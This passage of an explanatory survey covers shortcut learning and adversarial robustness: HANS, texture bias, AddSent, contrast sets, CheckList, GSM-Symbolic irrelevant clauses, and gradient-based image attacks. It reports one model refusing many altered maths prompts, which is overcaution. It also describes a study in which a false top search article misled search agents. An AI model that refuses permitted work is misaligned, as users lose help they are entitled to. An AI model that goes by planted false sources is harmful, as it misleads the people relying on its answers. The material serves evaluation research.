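| Lexical overlap: a premise entails any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence: it entails any unbroken series of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
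| Constituent: it entails any complete grammatical unit within it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

The same model scored 84% on MNLI. On HANS, BERT answered "entailment" nearly every time. Its average of about 55% is close to what guessing between two labels would give, but a model that guessed would get about half of each column right. Since BERT doesn't answer this way on MNLI, the overlap in words between the paired sentences is the likely reason. HANS can't show which of the three rules BERT follows, because every subsequence or constituent of a sentence also consists of words from that sentence, so lexical overlap alone would produce failures in all three rows.

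BERT also seems to have the grammar it needs. Although it got 0% on pairs that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor", the same pretrained model did well in other tests at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, which rarely required BERT to use this knowledge for inference.

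Retraining supports their explanation. Adding 30,000 pairs of the HANS type to MNLI's roughly 393,000 training pairs raised BERT's accuracy to about 100% on every part of HANS and left it at 84% on MNLI. But some of the gain on HANS came from learning the templates. In a further experiment that left some templates out of the added data, BERT got every subject-object swap right without having trained on any, but it got 0% on passive sentences that entail the hypothesis. The added data still included passives that don't entail it, so BERT had probably learned another shortcut, which was to answer "not entailed" to any passive.

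HANS is harder for people than its short sentences suggest. Crowdworkers averaged 76%, compared with 92% on MNLI in another study, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded 105 of 200 participants for missing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. Some of the sentences are known to mislead readers, such as "Before the actors presented the professors advised the manager", which seems at first to be about actors presenting professors. But the crowdworkers did about equally well on entailed pairs (75%) and non-entailed pairs (77%), so they weren't following the overlap rule.

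### Shape against texture, object against background

Photographs contain many cues at once, so image researchers set them against each other. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues used software that repaints one picture in the style of another to make 1,280 images with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. The measure is the shape bias:

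$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where $N_{\text{shape}}$ and $N_{\text{texture}}$ are the numbers of answers that match the shape and the texture. Answers that match neither don't count, and there were many of those.

| Who answered | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

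The networks could recognize the original objects, because Geirhos and colleagues had used only pictures that all four classified correctly. The researchers also repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, which shows that the preference for texture is not built into this type of network.

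Unlike a HANS pair, a cat with elephant skin has no correct label, and the researchers told participants so in the instructions. The experiment measures a preference, and whether that preference is a fault depends on the pictures a network has to classify. The measured shape bias also depends on how researchers make the images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the conflicting texture only from the background raises the same network's shape bias. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows images in which the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from. These objections cast doubt on small differences between networks, but hardly on one as large as that between 22% and 96%.

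Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) used both methods to study backgrounds in *Noise or Signal*, which keeps the two questions separate. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and vehicle. The backgrounds contain a usable cue, because networks trained on pictures with the object removed still classified about 40–50% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

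To test whether ordinary networks rely on backgrounds, researchers cut out the objects in pictures and pasted them onto other backgrounds. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 96.2% on the original pictures, 82.3% when the new background came from a picture of the same class, and 76.3% when it came from a random class. Only the 6-point difference between the last two scores measures reliance on the background's class. The initial 14-point drop comes mostly from the cutting and pasting. Without the same-class comparison, the researchers would have attributed the full 20-point drop to the background. The gap between same-class and random-class backgrounds was up to 14 points for other ImageNet-trained networks, and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on pictures of the nine classes in the test.

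Xiao and colleagues also report that they could get 87.5% of the objects misclassified by searching through many backgrounds for ones that misled the network. This is a worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary scenes mislead a network. Photographs of real objects in unusual places, such as those in ObjectNet, avoid the problems of pasting objects onto backgrounds.

### Do newer models still take these shortcuts?

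Models fine-tuned on a single dataset do use lexical overlap as a shortcut. *UNMASK* (2026) repeats the HANS result with a BERT model trained in the ordinary way, which scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. In *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025), fine-tuned models answered "entailment" for 94.7% of HANS pairs. Only half of the pairs are entailed, so the models' accuracy was at most about 55%.

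Large language models also rely on shortcuts. In NLI data, the verbs and other predicates of an entailed hypothesis tend to be more common words than those of its premise, perhaps because general words are more common than specific ones. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) found that large models rely on this difference even without NLI training, and that fine-tuning on NLI data makes them rely on it more. Worked examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. As Elazar and colleagues added more of them, GPT-3 became more accurate but changed its answer less often when they swapped part of the input.

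Data written by language models also contains shortcuts. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), hypothesis-only classifiers trained on sentences from one language model did much better on sentences from other language models than on SNLI. Text from different models apparently has patterns in common, much as text from different crowdworkers does.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard vision networks trained on a small version of ImageNet still rely mainly on texture. Networks also guided by language during training relied more on shape. This gives some reason to expect less texture bias in large vision-language models, which learn from pictures and text together, but the experiment used much smaller networks.

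These results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do on HANS or on images with conflicting cues. BERT learned the overlap rule from MNLI, where the rule nearly always works. A general model that answers from a prompt has had much more varied training, so it should do better on HANS. The word-frequency results are a reason to test this, preferably by changing one cue at a time. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) does so with language models that judge where another system's run went wrong. It moves a suspected cue and leaves the actual error in place, so a change in the model's judgment can only come from the cue.

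## Tests that edit existing questions and passages

HANS pairs come from templates, so they differ from ordinary NLI data in vocabulary and style as well as in the shortcut they test. Researchers can avoid most of these differences by changing one part of an existing test item. The topic, the style and most of the difficulty stay the same, and each edited item can be compared with its original. If a model gets the original right and the edited version wrong, the edit is the likely reason.

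### A misleading sentence in the passage

By 2017 the best system on SQuAD had an F1 score of 84.7%, compared with 91.2% for people. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) suspected that such systems mostly matched words between the question and the passage. To test this, they added a sentence to each passage that resembled the question but didn't answer it.

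According to one passage, John Elway led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When asked to name the quarterback who was 38 in that game, a system called BiDAF answered "John Elway". After researchers added the sentence "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV" to the passage, BiDAF answered "Jeff Dean".

Their main procedure, AddSent, produces such sentences in four steps:

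1. A program alters the question so that the new sentence can't answer the original one. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. A question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution turns into one about an NBC division and foreign distribution.
2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the real one from a fixed list of 26 types. For a person, the fake answer is "Jeff Dean".
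3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, such as "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each repair the statement, and three others discard versions that are ungrammatical or contradict the right answer.

AddSent then appends each surviving sentence to the passage in turn, runs the model, and keeps the version that produces the worst answer. A variant, AddOneSent, appends one surviving sentence at random without running the model. AddAny ignores grammar and searches for the ten words that lower the model's score most, choosing from common English words and the words of the question. AddCommon does the same with common words only.

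| Average F1 on 1,000 questions | Four main models | All 16 models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 75.7 | 75.4 | 92.6 |
| AddSent | 31.3 | 36.4 | 79.5 |
| AddOneSent | 43.4 | 46.6 | 89.2 |
| AddAny | 6.7 | not tested | not tested |
| AddCommon | 46.1 | not tested | not tested |

Much of people's measured 13-point loss on AddSent comes from keeping the worst of up to five results for each question, since people make occasional mistakes on any passage. If groups of readers independently erred on 7.4% of questions, at least one of five groups would err on $1-(1-0.074)^5 \approx 32\%$ of them, even if the added sentences had no effect. Mistakes cluster on the same hard questions, so the actual increase is smaller. On AddOneSent, which avoids this problem, people lost 3.4 points and the models lost about 29.

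The four main models took their answer from the added sentence in 96.6% of their errors on AddSent, compared with 27.3% for people. The models' successes also fit the suspicion about word matching. BiDAF was more likely to answer correctly despite the added sentence when the original passage repeated four or more consecutive words of the question.

AddAny causes the largest drop, but it mostly finds weaknesses of individual models. The word strings that lowered one version of BiDAF's score to 2.7 left a different model at 48.8. AddSent sentences chosen against the same version of BiDAF lowered the other three models' scores to between 32.7 and 38.3, which suggests a weakness the models share.

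Jia and Liang then trained BiDAF on passages with unrepaired AddSent sentences. Its score on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, with almost no loss on ordinary passages. Next they changed the fake answers, for example from "Jeff Dean" to "Charles Babbage", and moved the added sentence to the beginning of the passage. The retrained model scored 39.2 on this version, against 34.3 for a model without the extra training. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the usual fake answers. Since Jia and Liang made both changes at once, the result doesn't show which mattered more. *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (2019) describes a later version, AddSent-Diverse, with more varied sentences meant to keep models from learning such clues.

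### Edits that change the right answer

AddSent's edits don't change the right answer, so a system that got the original questions right would also get the edited ones right if it never changed its answers. Researchers need edits that do change the right answer to detect such a system.

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowdworkers to reverse the verdict of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers call these edits counterfactual because the new text shows what the reviewer might have written with the opposite opinion.

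| Training data | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, edited reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, edited reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 edited reviews | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

The Bi-LSTM, an older type of network without BERT's pretraining, did little better than guessing on the edited reviews. BERT scored only about 5 points lower on them than on the originals. Both models did far better on edited reviews when trained on a mix of original and edited reviews than when trained on the same number of originals, though BERT then scored 1.7 points lower on original reviews.

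Word counts explain much of the gain. In the original reviews, "horror" is more common in negative reviews and "romantic" in positive ones, and simple classifiers use both words as cues. Editors kept these words when they reversed a review's verdict, so in the combined data each appears about equally often under both labels, and $p(l \mid w)$, the measure that Poliak and colleagues used for NLI, moves towards 0.5. In the edited reviews alone, the association is reversed, which helps explain why models trained only on them did badly on the originals.

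Kaushik and colleagues also edited SNLI pairs. A BERT model trained on all of SNLI scored 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% when workers had rewritten the hypothesis, and 54.3% when they had rewritten the premise. The lowest score fits the hypothesis-only results, since the unchanged hypothesis still contains cues to the old label. A BERT model trained on 8,300 pairs, most of them edited, scored 64.6% on pairs with rewritten premises, against 44.6% for one trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs. On ordinary pairs, the model trained mostly on edited pairs scored 4.3 points lower than the other.

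In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had experts, usually the dataset's creators, edit test items to make contrast sets. A contrast set is a group of close variants of one test item. In one task, a model sees two pictures and decides whether a sentence about them is true. One original sentence describes two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing the dogs to cats, "two" to "three", or "similarly" to "differently" makes it false. The editors worked without a model, so that the sets wouldn't reflect the quirks of any one system.

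Across ten datasets, models scored between 4.6 and 25.7 points lower on the edited items than on the originals. On four of these datasets, researchers who hadn't written the edits scored only 0.4 to 6.8 points lower on the edited items, so the edits didn't make the items much harder for people.

Gardner and colleagues also report consistency, the share of sets in which a model gets every item right, including the original. On the picture task, accuracy was 76.4% on originals and 61.1% on edited items, but consistency was only 30.1%. That looks much worse than it is. With about two edits per original, independent errors would give

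$$0.764 \times 0.611^2 \approx 0.285$$

so the low figure mostly reflects the requirement to answer three questions correctly.

Consistency is more informative for a grammar program that had to decide which word a phrase belongs to. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency", it describes the demanding. The program chose correctly for 64.7% of original sentences and 46.0% of edited ones. If its errors were independent, its consistency would be about 30%, but it got both sentences right in only 17.3% of pairs. It probably tended to attach "with" to the same word whatever followed, just as a rule that ignores the changed word in a Winograd schema gives the same answer to both versions.

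Most edits took one to three minutes, so one expert can write 1,000 in roughly a week. A low score shows that the model fails on variants that experts consider part of the task, but a high score is weaker evidence that it can do the task, because the experts can't write every variant.

### CheckList: tests borrowed from software engineering

Software engineers often test a program by checking its outputs for chosen inputs, without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, which adapts this method to language models. Users list the abilities a task requires, such as handling negation or names, and write up to three types of test for each. The table gives the failure rates of Google's commercial program for classifying a text as positive, negative or neutral.

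| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: simple items with known answers | "The food is not poor." should be positive or neutral | 54.2% |
| Invariance: a change that shouldn't affect the answer | Replace "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet about a new flight | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: a change with a known effect | Add "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline, which shouldn't make it more positive | 34.6% |

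Minimum functionality tests usually use new sentences generated from templates. The other two types edit existing text and compare the model's answers before and after the edit, so researchers don't need to know the right answer. That let Ribeiro and colleagues use large numbers of unlabelled tweets. However, a model can pass an invariance test by giving the same wrong answer twice.

CheckList found failures in models with excellent benchmark scores. A BERT model with an F1 of 93.2 on SQuAD changed its answer 9.8% of the time when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence to the passage. The model also failed every item of the form "Aaron is an editor. Mark is an actor. Who is not an actor?"

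A high failure rate can also come from a mismatch between the test and the model's training. RoBERTa failed 95.4% of items such as "This aircraft is not private", which should be neutral. But its training data had only positive and negative labels, and the researchers counted an answer as neutral only if the model favored neither label strongly. RoBERTa failed only 2.6% of items such as "The food is not poor", where either a positive or a neutral answer was right.

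Eighteen people with experience in language processing each spent two hours testing a BERT model. Those who received the list of abilities and the templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those without help. In a five-hour session, Microsoft's team found previously unknown bugs in its own commercial program, which it had already tested extensively.

### How edits go wrong

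An edit can accidentally change the right answer, or fail to change it when it should. Jia and Liang checked 100 of BiDAF's failures on AddSent and found one such case. The program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic", so the added sentence still answered the question. Kaushik and colleagues rejected about 2% of the edited film reviews and discarded about 9% of the NLI data. These rates are low, but people had checked the edits. Unchecked edits by a program would probably contain more mistakes.

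Edited text can also sound odd. In one AddSent sentence, the "Alaskan Archipelago" consists almost entirely of hamsters. An SNLI editor made it certain that a cyclist was tall by putting her in a competition "for people above 7 ft". A BERT model could tell edited film reviews from originals with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, so editing keeps style only roughly constant.

There is also rarely a single smallest edit. When two workers reversed the sentiment of the same film review, the words they changed overlapped by only about a quarter. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small edits lead to simplistic changes, and let a language model rewrite reviews more freely. As training data, these rewrites beat hand-edited reviews in some settings. In testing, though, the more an edit changes, the harder it is to tell which change caused an error.

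### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

By 2024, leading models could solve nearly all of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. GPT-4o scored 95.0% on the originals and 94.9% on the new versions. Some smaller models' scores dropped more, such as Gemma 2 9B's, which fell from 87.0% to 79.1%.

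Mirzadeh and colleagues took these drops as a sign that GSM8K problems might have been in the training data. Ivanova and colleagues objected that the paper's statistical test treated the score on just 100 original problems as exact. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the drops are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

A second edit, which adds a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer, had a much larger effect. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". He has 190 kiwis, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. With such clauses, accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1% for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small model Phi-3-mini.

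Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that the models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. The kiwi error fits this explanation. But school problems rarely contain unnecessary numbers, so it's reasonable to expect each number to matter, and some of the added clauses are ambiguous. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". The intended answer ignores the donation, but a careful reader might subtract it. The paper gives no human scores, so it's unclear how often people would do this.

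Newer reasoning models can still have this problem. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) shows OpenAI's o3 trying to use the numbers in irrelevant sentences. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) adds a control that the original experiment lacked, comparing irrelevant clauses with neutral filler that also contains a number. When models wrote out their steps, the filler lowered accuracy by 5.2 points and the irrelevant clauses by about twice as much. Filler without numbers had no measurable effect. About half of the drop caused by irrelevant clauses therefore seems to come from the extra number, and the rest from the clause's apparent relevance.

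Leading models of 2026 cope well with several other edits. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of competition maths problems in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for some open models. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the altered prompts, so its score is a poor measure of its mathematical ability.

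Average accuracy can hide errors, however. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, placed long strings of made-up words before exam questions. GPT-5.5's accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks, but some questions became harder for it and others easier. To measure this, the researchers averaged the size of the change on each question, whatever its direction:

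$$\mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the change in the model's chance of answering question $i$ correctly. If one question goes from 90% to 50% and another from 50% to 90%, average accuracy stays the same but $\mathcal{I}$ is 40 points. After a correction for random variation between runs, GPT-5.5's value was between 1.4 and 4.9 points, and the highest value for any model was 13.6. The models answered with little or no reasoning, and more reasoning reduced the effect.

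These questions are difficult for most people, and made-up words don't lead a model toward any particular response. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about how models handle easy problems with a misleading clause. Current models still make errors on altered riddles in Humanity's First Exam.

### A false article at the top of the search results

Models that search the web encounter misleading text in ordinary use, not only in edited tests. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, studied this with four invented worlds containing 15,476 articles on 77 websites. They dropped questions that GPT-5 could answer without searching, which left 587. Each model answered every question ten times with the normal search results and ten times with one false article at the top of its first search results.

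In one example, a fictional law sets a maximum penalty of $2.5 million, and at least four independent articles give that figure. The false article puts the penalty at $8.7 million, cites an invented study, and calls the correct figure a common mistake. GPT-4o searched once, read the false article, and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence. GPT-5 sometimes read five or six articles, including accurate ones, and still gave the wrong figure.

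| | Normal results | False article on top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% |
| People | 98% | 93% |

Two smaller models answered almost nothing correctly in either condition. The prompt told all the models to be sceptical and to compare sources, and they could search and read for up to 100 rounds. Yet GPT-5 used the tools about as often with the false article (6.6 times per question) as without it (6.5 times).

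Unlike an AddSent sentence, the false article contradicts the right answer, so the model has to decide which source to trust. Shah and Ozgur suspect that models rely too much on the first result. They didn't test the same article further down the list, so their experiment can't separate the effect of its position from that of its content. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer search agents may do better.

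The human scores come from 50 questions about one world, and the researchers present them only as a check that the questions are solvable. Participants saw each question in both conditions, so some may have remembered their earlier answers, whereas the models started afresh each time. The 93% is also puzzling, since 50 questions with one answer each could yield 92% or 94% but not 93%. Still, these problems could hardly explain the 75-point gap between people and GPT-5.

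## Image changes computed to cause errors, and training on them

Anyone who reads an AddSent passage can see the added sentence. Edits to images can be much harder to notice, because an image consists of thousands of numbers and a program can change all of them slightly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, showed that such changes can make a network misclassify a picture that it had classified correctly. They looked for the smallest change $r$ to an image $x$ that produces a chosen wrong label $l$:

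$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixel values, and $\|r\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The last condition keeps every pixel value between 0 (darkest) and 1 (brightest). An exact solution is hard to compute, so the researchers minimized a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss for the label $l$, which falls as the network becomes more confident in that label.

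The search succeeded for every image on every network studied. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although they looked unchanged. Random changes reduce accuracy far less. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Computed changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced it to zero.

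### How tiny changes add up

Later studies usually fix a perturbation budget $\epsilon$, which limits how much an attacker may change an image. The most common version limits the change $\delta_i$ to each pixel value:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \le \epsilon$$

On the common brightness scale from 0 to 255, each pixel value may usually change by at most 8 levels for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and by at most 4 for ImageNet. These limits are written as 8/255 and 4/255.

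In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why such small changes are enough to cause errors. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of +0.1 or −0.1 and adds up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. A picture of a cat has a total of 3. An attacker lowers every pixel with a positive weight by 0.004, about one brightness level, and raises every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the total by only 0.0004, but together they lower it by 4, to −1, so the classifier answers "dog".

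In general, the total changes by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is now the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. If the attacker picked the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the total would typically change by about $\epsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or 0.04 in the example. This is why random noise of the same size rarely causes errors.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, but its gradient plays the same role. For each pixel value, the gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss $J$. The fast gradient sign method moves every value by the full budget in that direction:

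$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $y$ for the correct label. With this single step, Goodfellow and colleagues got GoogLeNet to classify a panda as a gibbon, using changes about as small as the finest difference that an ordinary image file can store. They also tested a linear classifier that tells the digits 3 and 7 apart. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25, which is easy to see but leaves the digits readable.

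In a nonlinear network, the best direction changes along the way, so several small steps work better than one large one. Projected gradient descent repeats the calculation after each step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves any pixel value that has left the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, compared the two methods on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist such changes. The network correctly classified 56.1% of the images changed by a single full step and 45.8% of those changed by 20 small steps.

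### Transfer to other networks

Both methods need the network's weights, but an attacker can compute the changes on one network and use them against another, which is called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the MNIST training images. The smallest changes that fooled the first network produced an error rate of only 5.9% on the second, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. Such a change moves an image barely across the first network's boundary between two classes, and the boundary is in a slightly different place in other networks. When they enlarged the changes from about 0.06 to 0.1, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for noise of that size.

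*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes single patterns that make a network misclassify most natural images they are added to. The same patterns also cause errors in other networks.

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer by linearity. If networks trained for the same task all behave much like the same linear classifier, a change that causes an error in one should cause the same error in the others. In their test, when a deep network and a linear classifier both misclassified an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. A less linear type of model gave the same wrong answer as the deep network in only 54.3% of their shared errors.

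### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Linearity explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why networks respond to patterns that people don't notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that these patterns do help predict the label. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't favor ears and tails over other cues that work equally well.

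They define a feature as any number $f(x)$ computed from an image, scaled to have an average of zero. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label, and robust if this remains true after the worst change within the budget:

$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\quad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

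A feature that is useful but not robust helps with ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They picked a target class for each image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. They changed the image slightly until an ordinary network classified it as the target, and then gave it the target's label. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

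| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a subset of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a fixed wrong class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. The strongest evidence is in the last row, where every dog in the training set has the same wrong label, for example "cat". A network that learned to recognize dogs by their visible shape would call the dogs in the test set cats and score close to zero. The actual network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned from the tiny changes.

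The experiment shows that these changes contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict what they show, but not that every adversarial example works this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed changes that fool one network but not others, and from which a new network learns nothing useful. Gabriel Goh found that visible features explain a small part of the accuracy when the wrong classes were chosen at random. They can't explain the result for fixed wrong classes, because there they point to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in general, since Ilyas and colleagues extracted them from networks trained to predict labels.

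The two explanations are compatible, because a network can learn faint but predictive patterns and then add them up almost linearly. The second explanation also accounts for transfer, because networks trained on similar data should find the same patterns. In support of this, Ilyas and colleagues found that the types of network that learned most from the apparently mislabelled images were the easiest to fool with changes computed on the original network.

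Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. Starting from random noise, they generated images that a CIFAR-10 network confidently assigned to one class. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while real photographs of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. If the region that a network labels "cat" fills almost the whole space of images, every picture of a dog lies close to it. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were more robust, as this explanation predicts. This correlation does not establish that smaller regions cause robustness, because training a network to resist small changes could itself shrink the regions.

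### Can the changes influence people?

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed image changes that fooled ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred to imitate the human eye. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 brightness levels, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet, so the changes were visible. 38 people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds and chose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

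To test whether such changes just make pictures harder to see, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture. The flipped pattern has the same strength and texture but no longer lines up with the object. Of 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the pattern upright than upside down, as did 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes and 23 of 32 for broccoli and cabbage.

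In a further test, participants had to choose between "cat" and "dog" for a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, that the researchers had altered towards one of the two. They chose that animal more often than chance in all three groups of pictures. But people with unlimited time generally recognized the original object, so the experiment doesn't show that people are as easy to fool as networks.

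Later work has found more overlap. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the changes computed for several networks and found shapes that people can recognize, such as a frog. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which images optimized on networks trained to resist small changes influenced people's judgments or affected activity in monkeys' visual cortex. Some of the patterns that networks use are therefore meaningful to people, though the tiny changes computed for a single ordinary network usually look like noise.

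### Training against the worst change

Adversarial training means training a model on inputs constructed to make it fail. Mądry and colleagues describe it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part finds the most harmful change to each image, and the outer part finds the weights that make even those changes as harmless as possible. Training alternates between two steps:

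1. Keep the weights fixed and use projected gradient descent to find a harmful change for each image in a small batch.
2. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them, using the original labels.

The program has to compute new changes for every batch, because changes that caused errors earlier may no longer do so. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps per image for CIFAR-10, which takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

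The first step needs a strong attack. When Mądry and colleagues trained a network with the fast gradient sign method and allowed large changes to the images, it learned to resist that method's changes but not those made by projected gradient descent. The network also has to be large enough. Small networks that could learn the task from ordinary images gave the same answer for every image when trained against projected gradient descent.

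Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after any change within the budget. The CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3% and a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The same type of network had a clean accuracy of 95.2% with ordinary training.

Nobody can try every possible change, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that a better attack may lower. Mądry and colleagues mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy for a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with that budget can turn every image the same shade of grey, so the true accuracy can't be much better than guessing. Researchers now often use AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks. Its developers used it to retest more than 50 defended models, and *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that in most cases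 the original robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points too high.

### The best scores and their cost

The leaderboard *RobustBench* ranks networks by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared the leaderboard's entries with networks trained in the ordinary way. The table shows the most robust network for each dataset at the usual budget, which is 8/255 for both CIFAR datasets. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes instead of ten.

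| Dataset | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
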